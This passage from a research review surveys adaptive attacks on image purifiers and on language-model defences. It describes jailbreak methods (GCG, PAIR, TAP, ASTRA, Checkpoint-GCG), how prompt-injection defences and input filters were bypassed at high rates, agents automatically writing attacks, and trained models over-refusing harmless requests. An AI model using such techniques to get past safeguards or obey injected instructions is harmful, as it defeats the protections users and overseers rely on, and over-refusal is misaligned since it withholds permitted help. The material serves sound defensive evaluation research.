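*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory needed to compute gradients, and large randomness. The usual shortcut of treating the purifier as the identity function is also less effective, because diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to unaltered images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the shortcut works reasonably well for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave most of an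 image's structure alone.

Attackers therefore need the exact gradient through the whole purification. To save memory, their programs discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in every earlier program of this kind that it examined. In some, rounding could make the diffusion model run at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes. Others averaged over too few random runs, or ignored some of the ways the input affects the output.

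The last error matters most for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate twice, which standard software does not do by default. The developers' test therefore lacked a meaningful gradient, and they reported about 92% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues attacked the defence with correct gradients and ran its random purification 128 times per image. For 96% to 97% of images, at least one purification led to a wrong label. When the defence took a majority vote over the 128 purifications, accuracy was 26% to 28%.

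These two figures differ so much because a randomised defence's result depends on how many times the evaluator runs it. Most earlier tests purified the final altered image only once. If an image fails in 20% of runs, one trial will usually miss the failure, but ten trials will reveal it 89% of the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that single trials underestimate the risk from attackers who submit the same image repeatedly. The next table shows how the gradients and the scoring rule affect results on CIFAR-10.

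| Purifier | Earlier program, one error in ten counts | Correct gradients, one error in ten counts | Correct gradients, majority vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 36.9% | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP, a guided version | 31.1% | 7.0% | 16.8% |

The gradients may not explain the whole difference between the first two columns, because the earlier tests used PGD and Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack. The one-error rule also makes the attack more likely to succeed, because the program purifies the image ten times at each of up to 100 steps, so the attack gets up to 1,000 chances to hit a rare error. The majority-vote figures are therefore better evidence of how much the attack itself achieved, but they measure a different and slower defence, since DiffPure normally purifies an image only once.

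DiffPure's single-trial results had been too high. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two earlier re-tests in which diffusion purification had a robust accuracy of about 46% to 47%, and Kassis and colleagues measured 48% with correct gradients and one trial.

Kassis and colleagues also wrote an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not easily hide. It left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. With an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy was still only 0.8%. But this attack limits visual difference as measured by a neural network, not the largest change to any pixel, so its success is a failure of coverage and does not refute a claim of robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255.

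*TARO* (2026) reports that its new purifier stayed substantially more robust under this attack than two standard diffusion purifiers, which fell to 0%. But Kassis and colleagues designed the attack for earlier purifiers, so this result can't show how the new one would fare against an attack designed for it.

### The case for realistic compression

The strongest evidence in favour of purification comes from *Keep It Real*, which studied defences that compress and then restore ImageNet photographs. Some compression models aim only to keep each pixel close to the original. Others also learn to make the result look like a natural photograph, by inventing plausible texture where detail has been lost. A model called CRDR has an adjustable setting for this realism, so its low-realism and high-realism versions can be compared directly. Accuracy under white-box PGD was as follows:

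| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

At 4/255, the high-realism version kept 31% of its original accuracy after 400 steps, while the low-realism version kept 17%. Realism therefore did more than improve accuracy on unaltered images.

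The study also tried several adaptive attacks, including one that replaced CRDR's gradient with the identity and another that used the gradient of a substitute network trained to imitate it. In the ten-step tests at 4/255, these two attacks left the high-realism version with 56% and 48% accuracy, while an attack using its own gradient left it with 36%. Computing the gradient at a different realism setting lowered accuracy only slightly more, to 34.5%. *Keep It Real* concludes that the robustness does not come from gradient masking.

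That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. In the study's plots, the loss varied about six times as much with CRDR as without it, at both realism settings. All the attacks in the main comparison used gradients, and the black-box attack only transferred adversarial examples from the undefended classifier. A gradient-free search of the whole system would be a useful further test. CRDR also led two adversarially trained networks after ten steps of PGD, with 35.9% accuracy to their 33.2% and 28.0%. Its accuracy almost halved when the attack had 400 steps, so it might lose that lead in a longer test.

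Combining purification with adversarial training also did not improve robustness. Placing CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench lowered robust accuracy for every one.

### Can a program write the attack?

An adaptive attacker has to work out why existing attacks fail, and the reason differs between defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

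*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) automated part of the work of designing adaptive attacks. Its program searches through combinations of components from earlier adaptive attacks. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better. According to the paper, automation could not yet find truly new attacks.

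Language-model agents can go further, because they can read a defence's code and write new programs. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents 51 defences from real research code and 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its original value. The agents worked in four stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best on real code, got this far with the 51 real defences:

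| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working multi-step attack | 11 |

No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, mostly for the mundane reason that the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. Other obstacles were closer to what makes adaptive attacks hard. One agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that added up the pixels, which was nonzero but useless. The agents never found the right fix when a gradient existed but didn't help the attack.

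The agents improved quickly. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published a few months later, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching exercises. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

Results from 2026 support the same conclusion, though the attacks targeted language models. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised white-box attack algorithms, starting from more than 30 published methods. The best new algorithm succeeded on up to 80% of harmful requests against one safety model, while existing methods succeeded on fewer than 50%, according to the paper's updated abstract. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants have also written attacks tailored to particular defences against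 hidden instructions. The 2020 verdict that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is therefore out of date.

### When has a developer tried hard enough?

Developers can fairly object that adaptive testing has no clear stopping point. Zhang and colleagues describe it as applying known techniques "until the defense breaks" or the attacker has tried everything, and they ask developers to cover all possible strategies. Nobody can do that, so a critic can always say that a better attack might succeed. Adaptive attacks are also hard to compare, because a low score may reflect a weak defence or an unusually persistent attacker.

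Increasing an attack's budget until the defence's accuracy stops falling partly solves this problem. *Keep It Real* would have reported nearly twice as much accuracy if it had stopped at ten steps instead of 400. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from averaging more than 100 random gradients per step. But a plateau shows only that one attack has reached its limit. For example, running more steps would not have revealed the need to remove CrossMax.

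Automated attackers offer a more practical stopping point, because a developer can give an agent a fixed budget and another team can repeat the test. *Claudini* proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating defences. The standard would rise with each new generation of agents, so developers would have to retest their defences.

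## Do adversarially trained language models resist both families of attack?

Most adversarially trained language models resist the kind of jailbreak they trained on but remain vulnerable to at least one other kind. Their resistance differs most between gradient-based attacks that add meaningless text to a harmful request and gradient-free attacks that reword it. These attacks differ in what they change as well as in how they search, so a difference in resistance doesn't by itself show that training has masked the gradients.

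### Suffixes, embeddings and rewording

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient-based jailbreak, adds a suffix of tokens to a harmful request. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to start its answer with a chosen phrase of agreement, and the result usually looks like gibberish. Tokens can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. It then runs the model on hundreds of altered suffixes, keeps the best one and repeats. At the common settings of 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, GCG runs the model about 256,000 times for a single request.

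Embedding-space attacks avoid the difficulty with tokens. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker who has the weights can change those numbers directly with PGD. The changed numbers usually don't match any real text, so an attacker couldn't type them into a chatbot. But the attack needs only a few gradient steps, which makes it practical for training.

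The main gradient-free attacks produce readable prompts:

- Persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) are paraphrases of the request, which another language model writes using one of 40 persuasion strategies.
- Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) has an attacker model rewrite the request, read the target's answer and try again. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that it finds jailbreaks within twenty queries, a more than 250-fold improvement on GCG.
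- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends PAIR by trying several rewrites at each step and dropping the weak ones.
- AutoDAN is an evolutionary search that recombines and mutates pieces of readable prompts.
- Human jailbreaks are fixed prompts that users have written and shared.

### How developers generate attacks for training

An attack on a classifier pushes an image away from its correct label. An attack on a language model pushes it towards a particular harmful answer, and adversarial training pushes back. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, write the training loss as

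$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid\hat x)\big]}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y_s\mid\hat x)\big]}_{\text{toward}}\;\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{utility}}$$

*x̂* is a harmful request after the attack has altered it, *ŷ* is the harmful answer and *y_s* is a refusal. Minimising the "away" term makes the harmful answer less likely, and minimising the "toward" term makes the refusal more likely. In the utility term, *x* is an ordinary request and *y* is a good answer to it. Without this term, a model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything.

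The main training methods use similar losses but search different perturbation sets for *x̂*:

| Method | Changes allowed in training | How it finds them |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | any suffix of a fixed length | GCG |
| Continuous adversarial training (CAT) | small shifts in the embeddings of the request | gradient steps |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | shifts in the model's hidden states | gradient steps |
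| PAP-AT | paraphrases | another language model |
| MixAT | paraphrases, plus small shifts in their embeddings | another language model, then gradient steps |

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced both R2D2 and a widely used collection of harmful requests. GCG took 20 minutes to produce one suffix on a single GPU, far too long to start afresh at every training step. R2D2 therefore reuses its suffixes:

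1. Keep a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with a suffix.
2. Before each weight update, pick eight of them and run five steps of GCG on each against the current model.
3. Update the weights using the away, toward and utility terms.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the suffixes stay varied.

Over the 500 training updates, a suffix that was never reset would have received about 110 steps of GCG on average, while a typical test uses 500. Full GCG attacks still succeeded on only 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with about 31% for the Llama 2 chat models. But Mazeika and colleagues found smaller gains against PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot, in which an attacker model writes new prompts after seeing examples of earlier ones. They suggested that developers may need to train on several different attacks.

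CAT replaces GCG with an embedding-space attack. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) let each token's embedding move an ℓ2 distance of up to 7.5% of the average embedding size for Zephyr-7B. Their attack takes ten steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, while R2D2's needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes. Over all of training, CAT needs at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2.

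The form of the away term also matters. R2D2 minimises −log(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of the harmful answer. Once *P* has fallen to 1%, this loss is only 0.01, so lowering *P* further barely reduces it. CAT minimises log *P*, which falls by another 4.6 when *P* drops from 1% to 0.01%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's version gave their models a much worse balance of safety and usefulness. But log *P* can fall without limit, and in early experiments it dominated training until models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off beyond which lowering *P* reduces the loss very little. A variant called CAPO drops the utility examples and instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

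It isn't obvious that training on inputs nobody can type should help against typed jailbreaks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on how models learn from examples in a prompt. LAT applies the same kind of training deeper in the network, by altering the hidden states that pass between layers.

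MixAT first paraphrases a request with PAP, then runs CAT's attack on the embeddings of the paraphrase. By default it does this for half of the training batches and attacks the original wording in the rest. Each attack searches a ball of embeddings no larger than CAT's, but many of these balls are centred on paraphrases that are already good at misleading the model.

### One comparison, seven tests

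Dékány and colleagues compared these methods on the same 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. They made each request directly and also used six attacks. The table shows attack success rates for versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | Human jailbreaks | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
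| R2D2 | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 15% | 7.5% | 45% | 77.5% |
| CAT, released model | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 70% |
| LAT, more robust version | 20% | 30% | 27.5% | 30% | 2.5% | 15% | 52.5% |
| PAP-AT (paraphrases only) | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

The last column gives the At Least One (ALO) score, the share of requests for which at least one of the seven tests produced a harmful answer. This is worst-case scoring expressed as a failure rate. The seven tests have an average success rate of 21% against R2D2, but its ALO score is 77.5%. PAP produced harmful answers to 26 of the 40 requests, and the other tests did so for five more.

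The model trained with R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but failed against most paraphrases. The model trained on paraphrases stopped nearly all paraphrases but failed against more than half of the GCG attacks. The two models have the same ALO score.

MixAT did much better than either, and training on more kinds of attack was only part of the reason. In one variant, every training example was a paraphrase with an embedding-space attack on top. Compared with training on paraphrases alone, adding the embedding shifts reduced GCG's success from 55% to 2.5% and the ALO score from 77.5% to 12.5%. DualAT, a variant that trained on paraphrases and embedding shifts separately, had an ALO score of 22.5%. Generating new attacks against the model as it trained also helped. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance against the original model, MixAT's ALO score rose from 15% to 25%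 on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama3-8B.

PAP had a 0% success rate against MixAT, but MixAT trains on PAP. PAIR and TAP also reword requests, as PAP does, so GCG is a better test of whether MixAT's robustness carries over to other kinds of attack. GCG was MixAT's main weakness on Zephyr-7B. Its success rate was 12.5% on Zephyr-7B, 22.5% on Llama3-8B and 40% on Mistral-7B, whose ALO score was 52.5%. Including some GCG suffixes in training lowered the rate to 2.5% on both Zephyr-7B and Llama3-8B, but made training about eight times as expensive.

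### How far to trust the figures

With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, and a result of 0 out of 40 is consistent with a true success rate of about 7%. Results also vary between runs because most of the attacks involve random choices. Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times on the same CAT model, and it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. The model's ALO score across five attacks was 70%, 40% and 55% in the same three runs, while MixAT's stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%. On a larger set of 240 requests, without GCG or human jailbreaks, CAT scored 56.2% and MixAT 6.7%. MixAT's advantage over CAT is therefore much larger than the noise, but differences of a few requests in the main table could easily be due to chance.

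R2D2's 7.5% under PAIR is especially doubtful. Xhonneux and colleagues list 60% for the same released model, and HarmBench's own figure is 48%. Dékány and colleagues also tried PAIR on harmful requests from another collection, XSTest, and it succeeded 87.5% of the time. R2D2 may have learned to recognise the style of HarmBench requests, or the attackers in these tests may have differed in strength. Either way, the main table makes R2D2 look more resistant to rewording than it is.

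A worst-case score also accumulates judging errors. If a judge wrongly counted 2% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors were independent, a perfectly safe model would get an ALO score of about 13% from seven tests. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the simple word-matching judges of earlier papers, changing only the length of the model's answers could alter the success rate by up to 30%. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven language models and finds that their ranking depends on how evaluators measure success. Success rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

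### Gradient-free attacks do not succeed or fail together

CAT's results on larger models show an even greater contrast between GCG and PAIR. Each cell in the next table gives the attack success rate without a defence, then with CAT. Dékány and colleagues trained all four CAT models themselves, so the Zephyr-7B figures differ from those for the released model.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human jailbreaks |
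|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 55% | 90% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama3-8B | 47.5% → 7.5% | 67.5% → 70% | 22.5% → 0% | 82.5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% → 5% | 82.5% → 72.5% | 37.5% → 0% | 100% → 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 65% | 17.5% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

On Llama3-8B, CAT stopped most GCG attacks, which are gradient-based, and nearly all AutoDAN attacks and human jailbreaks, which are gradient-free. It gave no protection against PAIR, which is also gradient-free. The GCG and PAIR results alone might suggest gradient masking, but CAT's success against the other gradient-free attacks is evidence against it.

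A more likely explanation is that PAIR rewrites the harmful request itself, while AutoDAN and human jailbreaks, like GCG, usually add text around the request and leave its wording unchanged. CAT trains on small shifts around the original wording, so a thorough rewrite may fall well outside the region that training covered. This would be the same kind of coverage failure as when an image classifier trained on ℓ∞ noise is attacked with rotations.

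### Separating the search from the changes

GCG and PAIR differ in both the search method and the changes they can make to a prompt, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. An evaluator needs four attacks, with a gradient-based and a gradient-free search for both suffixes and rewordings. If gradient masking is the problem, the gradient-free search for suffixes should succeed where GCG fails. Both suffix searches should fail and both rewording searches should succeed if the problem is that training didn't cover rewordings.

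*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) provides the most useful missing result for R2D2. Its attack places the harmful request in a fixed template and uses random search to find a suffix. The search changes a few neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps each change that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with a chosen word. This is much like Square Attack, an earlier attack on image models. The next table combines the paper's results with HarmBench's.

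| What the attacker changes | Search with gradients | No gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a suffix | GCG: 6% | template alone: 8%; with random search: 12% |
| Rewords or restructures the prompt | no result | PAIR: 48%; TAP: 61%; prompt with an example to imitate: 90% |

Against R2D2, random search succeeded on only two more of the 50 requests than the template alone. The same method raised the success rate from 0% to 100% on Llama-3-Instruct-8B and from 20% to 84% on Gemma-7B, so the small gain on R2D2 wasn't simply due to a weak search. R2D2 therefore seems to resist suffixes whether or not the attacker uses gradients.

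The prompt with an example to imitate succeeded against R2D2 90% of the time without search and 100% of the time with random search. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose it because R2D2 had trained on one prompt structure, a request followed by a suffix. They tested the template and the example prompt on the same requests with the same judge, so a change in measurement can't explain the jump from 12% to 90%. The GCG, PAIR and TAP figures come from HarmBench, which used different requests and a different judge, so the small difference between 6% and 12% means little.

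GCG's design also makes gradient masking a less likely explanation. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on hundreds of them. An uninformative gradient alone would not stop it, because it would still work roughly as a random search with a very large number of queries. A misleading gradient could still keep useful tokens off the shortlist.

Two gradient-free suffix searches failed against models trained with CAT. Dékány and colleagues ran BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time using the model's output probabilities. It succeeded on 87.5% of requests against the undefended Zephyr-7B and on none against the CAT or MixAT versions. Xhonneux and colleagues tried the attack with the template and random search on CAT versions of Zephyr-7B and Phi-3-Mini. It never succeeded on these, but always did on the undefended Phi-3-Mini. However, they used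 the published settings, and the same attack did little against R2D2 until the attack's developers changed the prompt structure.

Xhonneux and colleagues also argue that their models don't mask gradients. An embedding-space attack with no limit on perturbation size drove the loss to zero on all their models, so the gradients aren't completely useless. But the image defence Feature Scatter passed the same check even though PGD greatly overstated its robustness. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under the embedding-space attack and under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models. Because both attacks use gradients, the correlation also can't show how the models would fare against a gradient-free search.

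The table's cell for gradient-based searches for rewordings is also empty for CAT and MixAT. One version of GCG produces more readable suffixes, but it still adds text to an unchanged request. Testing an attack that uses gradients to reword the request itself would show whether gradients help an attacker find the prompts that PAIR finds. The evaluator would also need to run the attack on undefended models, to check whether a failure comes from the defense or from an attack that is bad at rewording.

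Better attacks are now available for the suffix row. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduced RAILS, a gradient-free search that matches gradient-based methods and succeeds almost every time on several open models. Since RAILS is about as strong as GCG on ordinary models, a large gap between their success rates on an adversarially trained model would be good evidence of gradient masking.

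### The cost in refused requests

A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, so an attack success rate means little without a measure of how often the model answers harmless requests. Dékány and colleagues measured this with two tests. "Harmless" has 40 simple requests in the same style as HarmBench's, such as asking for a story. XSTest has 250 safe requests designed to reveal models that refuse too readily. A third benchmark, MT-Bench, scores the quality of answers in conversation. All the figures below are for Zephyr-7B.

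| Training | ALO score | Harmless requests answered | XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 61.4 |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 30% | 33.6% | 50.2 |
| CAT, released model | 70% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 55.5 |
| LAT, more robust version | 52.5% | 45% | 38.4% | 54.4 |
| PAP-AT (paraphrases only) | 77.5% | 97.5% | 94.0% | 54.1 |
| MixAT | 15% | 97.5% | 74.0% | 54.3 |
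| MixAT with some GCG | 7.5% | 92.5% | 56.4% | 54.6 |

R2D2 refused most harmless requests and still failed against most paraphrases of harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues traced both problems to HarmBench, which usually phrases its requests as commands. The model had partly learned to refuse that grammatical form. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the polite form could also get it to answer a harmful request.

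Standard knowledge tests did not reveal how often R2D2 refused to answer. It scored 80.1% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 81.0% for the undefended model. Evaluators usually run these tests without the chat template, the hidden markers that identify text as a conversation, and R2D2 refused far more often with the template.

The LAT version in the table scored 22.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. A second LAT version answered 93.2% of XSTest requests but had an ALO score of 97.5%. Dékány and colleagues trained both versions themselves and found LAT hard to tune. The LAT developers' own Llama3-8B model had a much better ALO score of 40%, but retraining it from the public code gave 67.5%. Some of LAT's poor results may therefore come from the settings rather than the method.

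MixAT's apparent balance between robustness and usefulness on Zephyr-7B may depend on the random seed. Three training runs with different seeds answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest requests. MixAT refused more often on the other models in the main comparison, answering 40.0% of XSTest requests on Llama3-8B, 40.4% on Qwen2.5-14B and 47.2% on Qwen2.5-32B, while the undefended models answered at least 98%. Its MT-Bench score on Qwen2.5-14B also fell from 85.3 to 62.3. Much of its robustness on these models may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

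Refusing more often doesn't guarantee robustness, however, and the variant of MixAT trained only on paraphrases with embedding shifts suggests that a model can be robust without refusing more. It answered 93.6% of XSTest requests, about the same share as the model trained on paraphrases alone, and had an ALO score of 12.5%. This result comes from a single run on one small model, but it deserves a larger test.

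### Giving hard examples more weight

A newer method, WARDEN, keeps the attacks of CAT, CAPO or MixAT and changes how training combines their losses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average loss over *n* adversarial examples with

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

where *Lᵢ* is the loss on one example. A smaller τ puts more weight on the hardest examples, and WARDEN adjusts τ during training. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Ordinary averaging gives each a quarter of the weight. With τ = 1, the hardest example gets about 95% of the weight, so the next update mostly improves the model's response to that one.

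WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate against CAPO on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%, and against MixAT on Zephyr-7B from 1.25% to 0%. These averages cover direct requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, again on 40 requests. They leave out PAP, PAIR and TAP, the rewording attacks that most often defeated CAT, so even 0% doesn't show that WARDEN resists rewording. One version of WARDEN also reached 0% on Llama3-8B but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

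The same experiments included an independent re-test of the released CAT model. GCG succeeded on 15% of requests, compared with 5% in Dékány and colleagues' test, a difference of four requests. Human jailbreaks and AutoDAN again almost always failed. CAT's resistance to attacks that leave the request's wording unchanged therefore held up in a second team's tests, but that team did not repeat the PAIR or TAP tests.

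## What happens when attackers adapt to a language-model defence?

The tests of R2D2, CAT, LAT and MixAT used existing attacks, mostly without tailoring them to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published language-model defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

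Two of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks repeat four steps. They propose candidate inputs, score how close each one comes to the attacker's goal, select the best, and update whatever produces the next candidates. Square Attack, which searches for image changes, fits the same description. Nasr and colleagues used one attack from each of four families:

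- The gradient-based attack is GCG, in its original form.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model makes five attempts in a row and sees the target's answer and a score after each. It does this 32 times per example, and training shifts its weights towards the attempts that scored well. The attacker model also reads the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.
- In the evolutionary search, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, eight at a time, and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search gives up after 800 queries.
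- For human red-teaming, more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They watched how the target responded and revised their text.

The table shows the automated results. Spotlighting and the defences below it, except Data Sentinel, were protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | trains the model on planted instructions | reinforcement learning | 100% |
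| Meta SecAlign | trains the model to prefer the user's instructions | search | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model to derail its own harmful answers | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| RPO | adds an optimised prompt | gradient-based | 96% |
| RPO | adds an optimised prompt | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the data | search | 95% |
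| PromptGuard | filters inputs | search | 94% |
| Protect AI | filters inputs | search | 90% |
| Model Armor | filters inputs | search | 90% |
| PIGuard | filters inputs | search | 71% |
| MELON | runs the model twice and compares its actions | search | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | tests the input with a hidden task | reinforcement learning | bypassed in every case |

Attacks on MELON succeed more often when the attacker knows how it works. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without these details. When given a full description of MELON, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it found injections that take effect only when the user's real request is present.

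### Why training on attacks did so little

StruQ and Meta SecAlign both train a model to treat text inside special markers as data and ignore any instructions there. Meta SecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate for the fixed injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants use tools such as email and calendars. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, fixed injections succeeded 35% of the time against the undefended Llama 3.3 70B and 5% against Meta SecAlign, which is built on it. When the attack instead searched for injections that worked, it succeeded 100% of the time against Llama and 96% against Meta SecAlign. Training slowed the search somewhat, raising the median number of queries before a success from 14 to 37.

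Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with early adversarial training on images, where training on weak or precomputed attacks gave little protection against stronger ones. They argue that adversarial training has produced real robustness only when it searched for new attacks as the model changed, and only against the kinds of input change included in that search. The three trained defences in the study fit this account, but the study did not include a language-model defence that searches for new attacks during training, such as R2D2 or MixAT.

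### Gradients lose their advantage on text

For most image classifiers, gradient-based attacks are the strongest for a given amount of computation. But for language models, Nasr and colleagues find current gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommend attacks that work on the text directly. A small change in wording can greatly alter a model's behaviour, so the gradient at one prompt is a poor guide to how the model will respond to a slightly different one.

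Nasr and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on only one defence, RPO, where the gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement-learning attack 98%. But RPO adds a prompt and doesn't change the model's weights, and they saw no measurable difference between the attacks that work with such prompts and those that work without them. The comparison therefore can't show how well gradient-based attacks would work against a defence that retrains the model.

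Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, tested how much the gradient contributes to GCG. On 50 injection tasks, they compared ordinary GCG with a version that picked its candidate tokens at random. Both had GCG's usual budget and, averaged over several runs, did about equally well. GCG was in effect a random search in that setting, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a better gradient-based attack would work.

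### Better-informed gradient attacks

SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta SecAlign, had looked especially strong against GCG. *SecAlign* (2024) reported success rates of 1% and 8% for the strongest attacks on two models and noted that GCG's loss stayed high throughout the search. The paper suggested that this might mean language models are easier to secure than image classifiers.

Pandya and colleagues instead changed the loss that the attacker minimises. Language models contain many attention heads, each of which divides its attention among the earlier tokens when the model produces the next one. Their attack, ASTRA, first minimises

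$$\sum_{h} w_h\Big(1-\sum_{j\in J} a_{h,j}\Big)$$

Here *a*ₕ,ⱼ is the share of head *h*'s attention that goes to token *j*, and *J* contains the tokens of the injected instruction. If a head gives 70% of its attention to that instruction, its term is 0.3. The weight *w*ₕ is larger for heads that strongly affect the attacker's chosen output. Once the model is attending mostly to the injection, ASTRA switches to ordinary GCG.

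With a 20-token suffix, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of 40 tasks against a Mistral model trained with SecAlign, and ASTRA succeeded on 75%. GCG missed suffixes that would have worked, since ASTRA found them at the same length using a better loss. On a Llama 3 model, the success rates were 12.5% for GCG and 20% for ASTRA. They rose to 45% and 72.5% when the attacker could also add 15 tokens before the instruction, partly because this allowed a larger set of changes.

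A good starting point can help even more. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, introduced Checkpoint-GCG, which uses copies of the model saved during defensive training:

1. Find a suffix that works on an early copy, which is still easy to attack.
2. Use that suffix as the starting point for an attack on the next copy.
3. Repeat until reaching the finished model.

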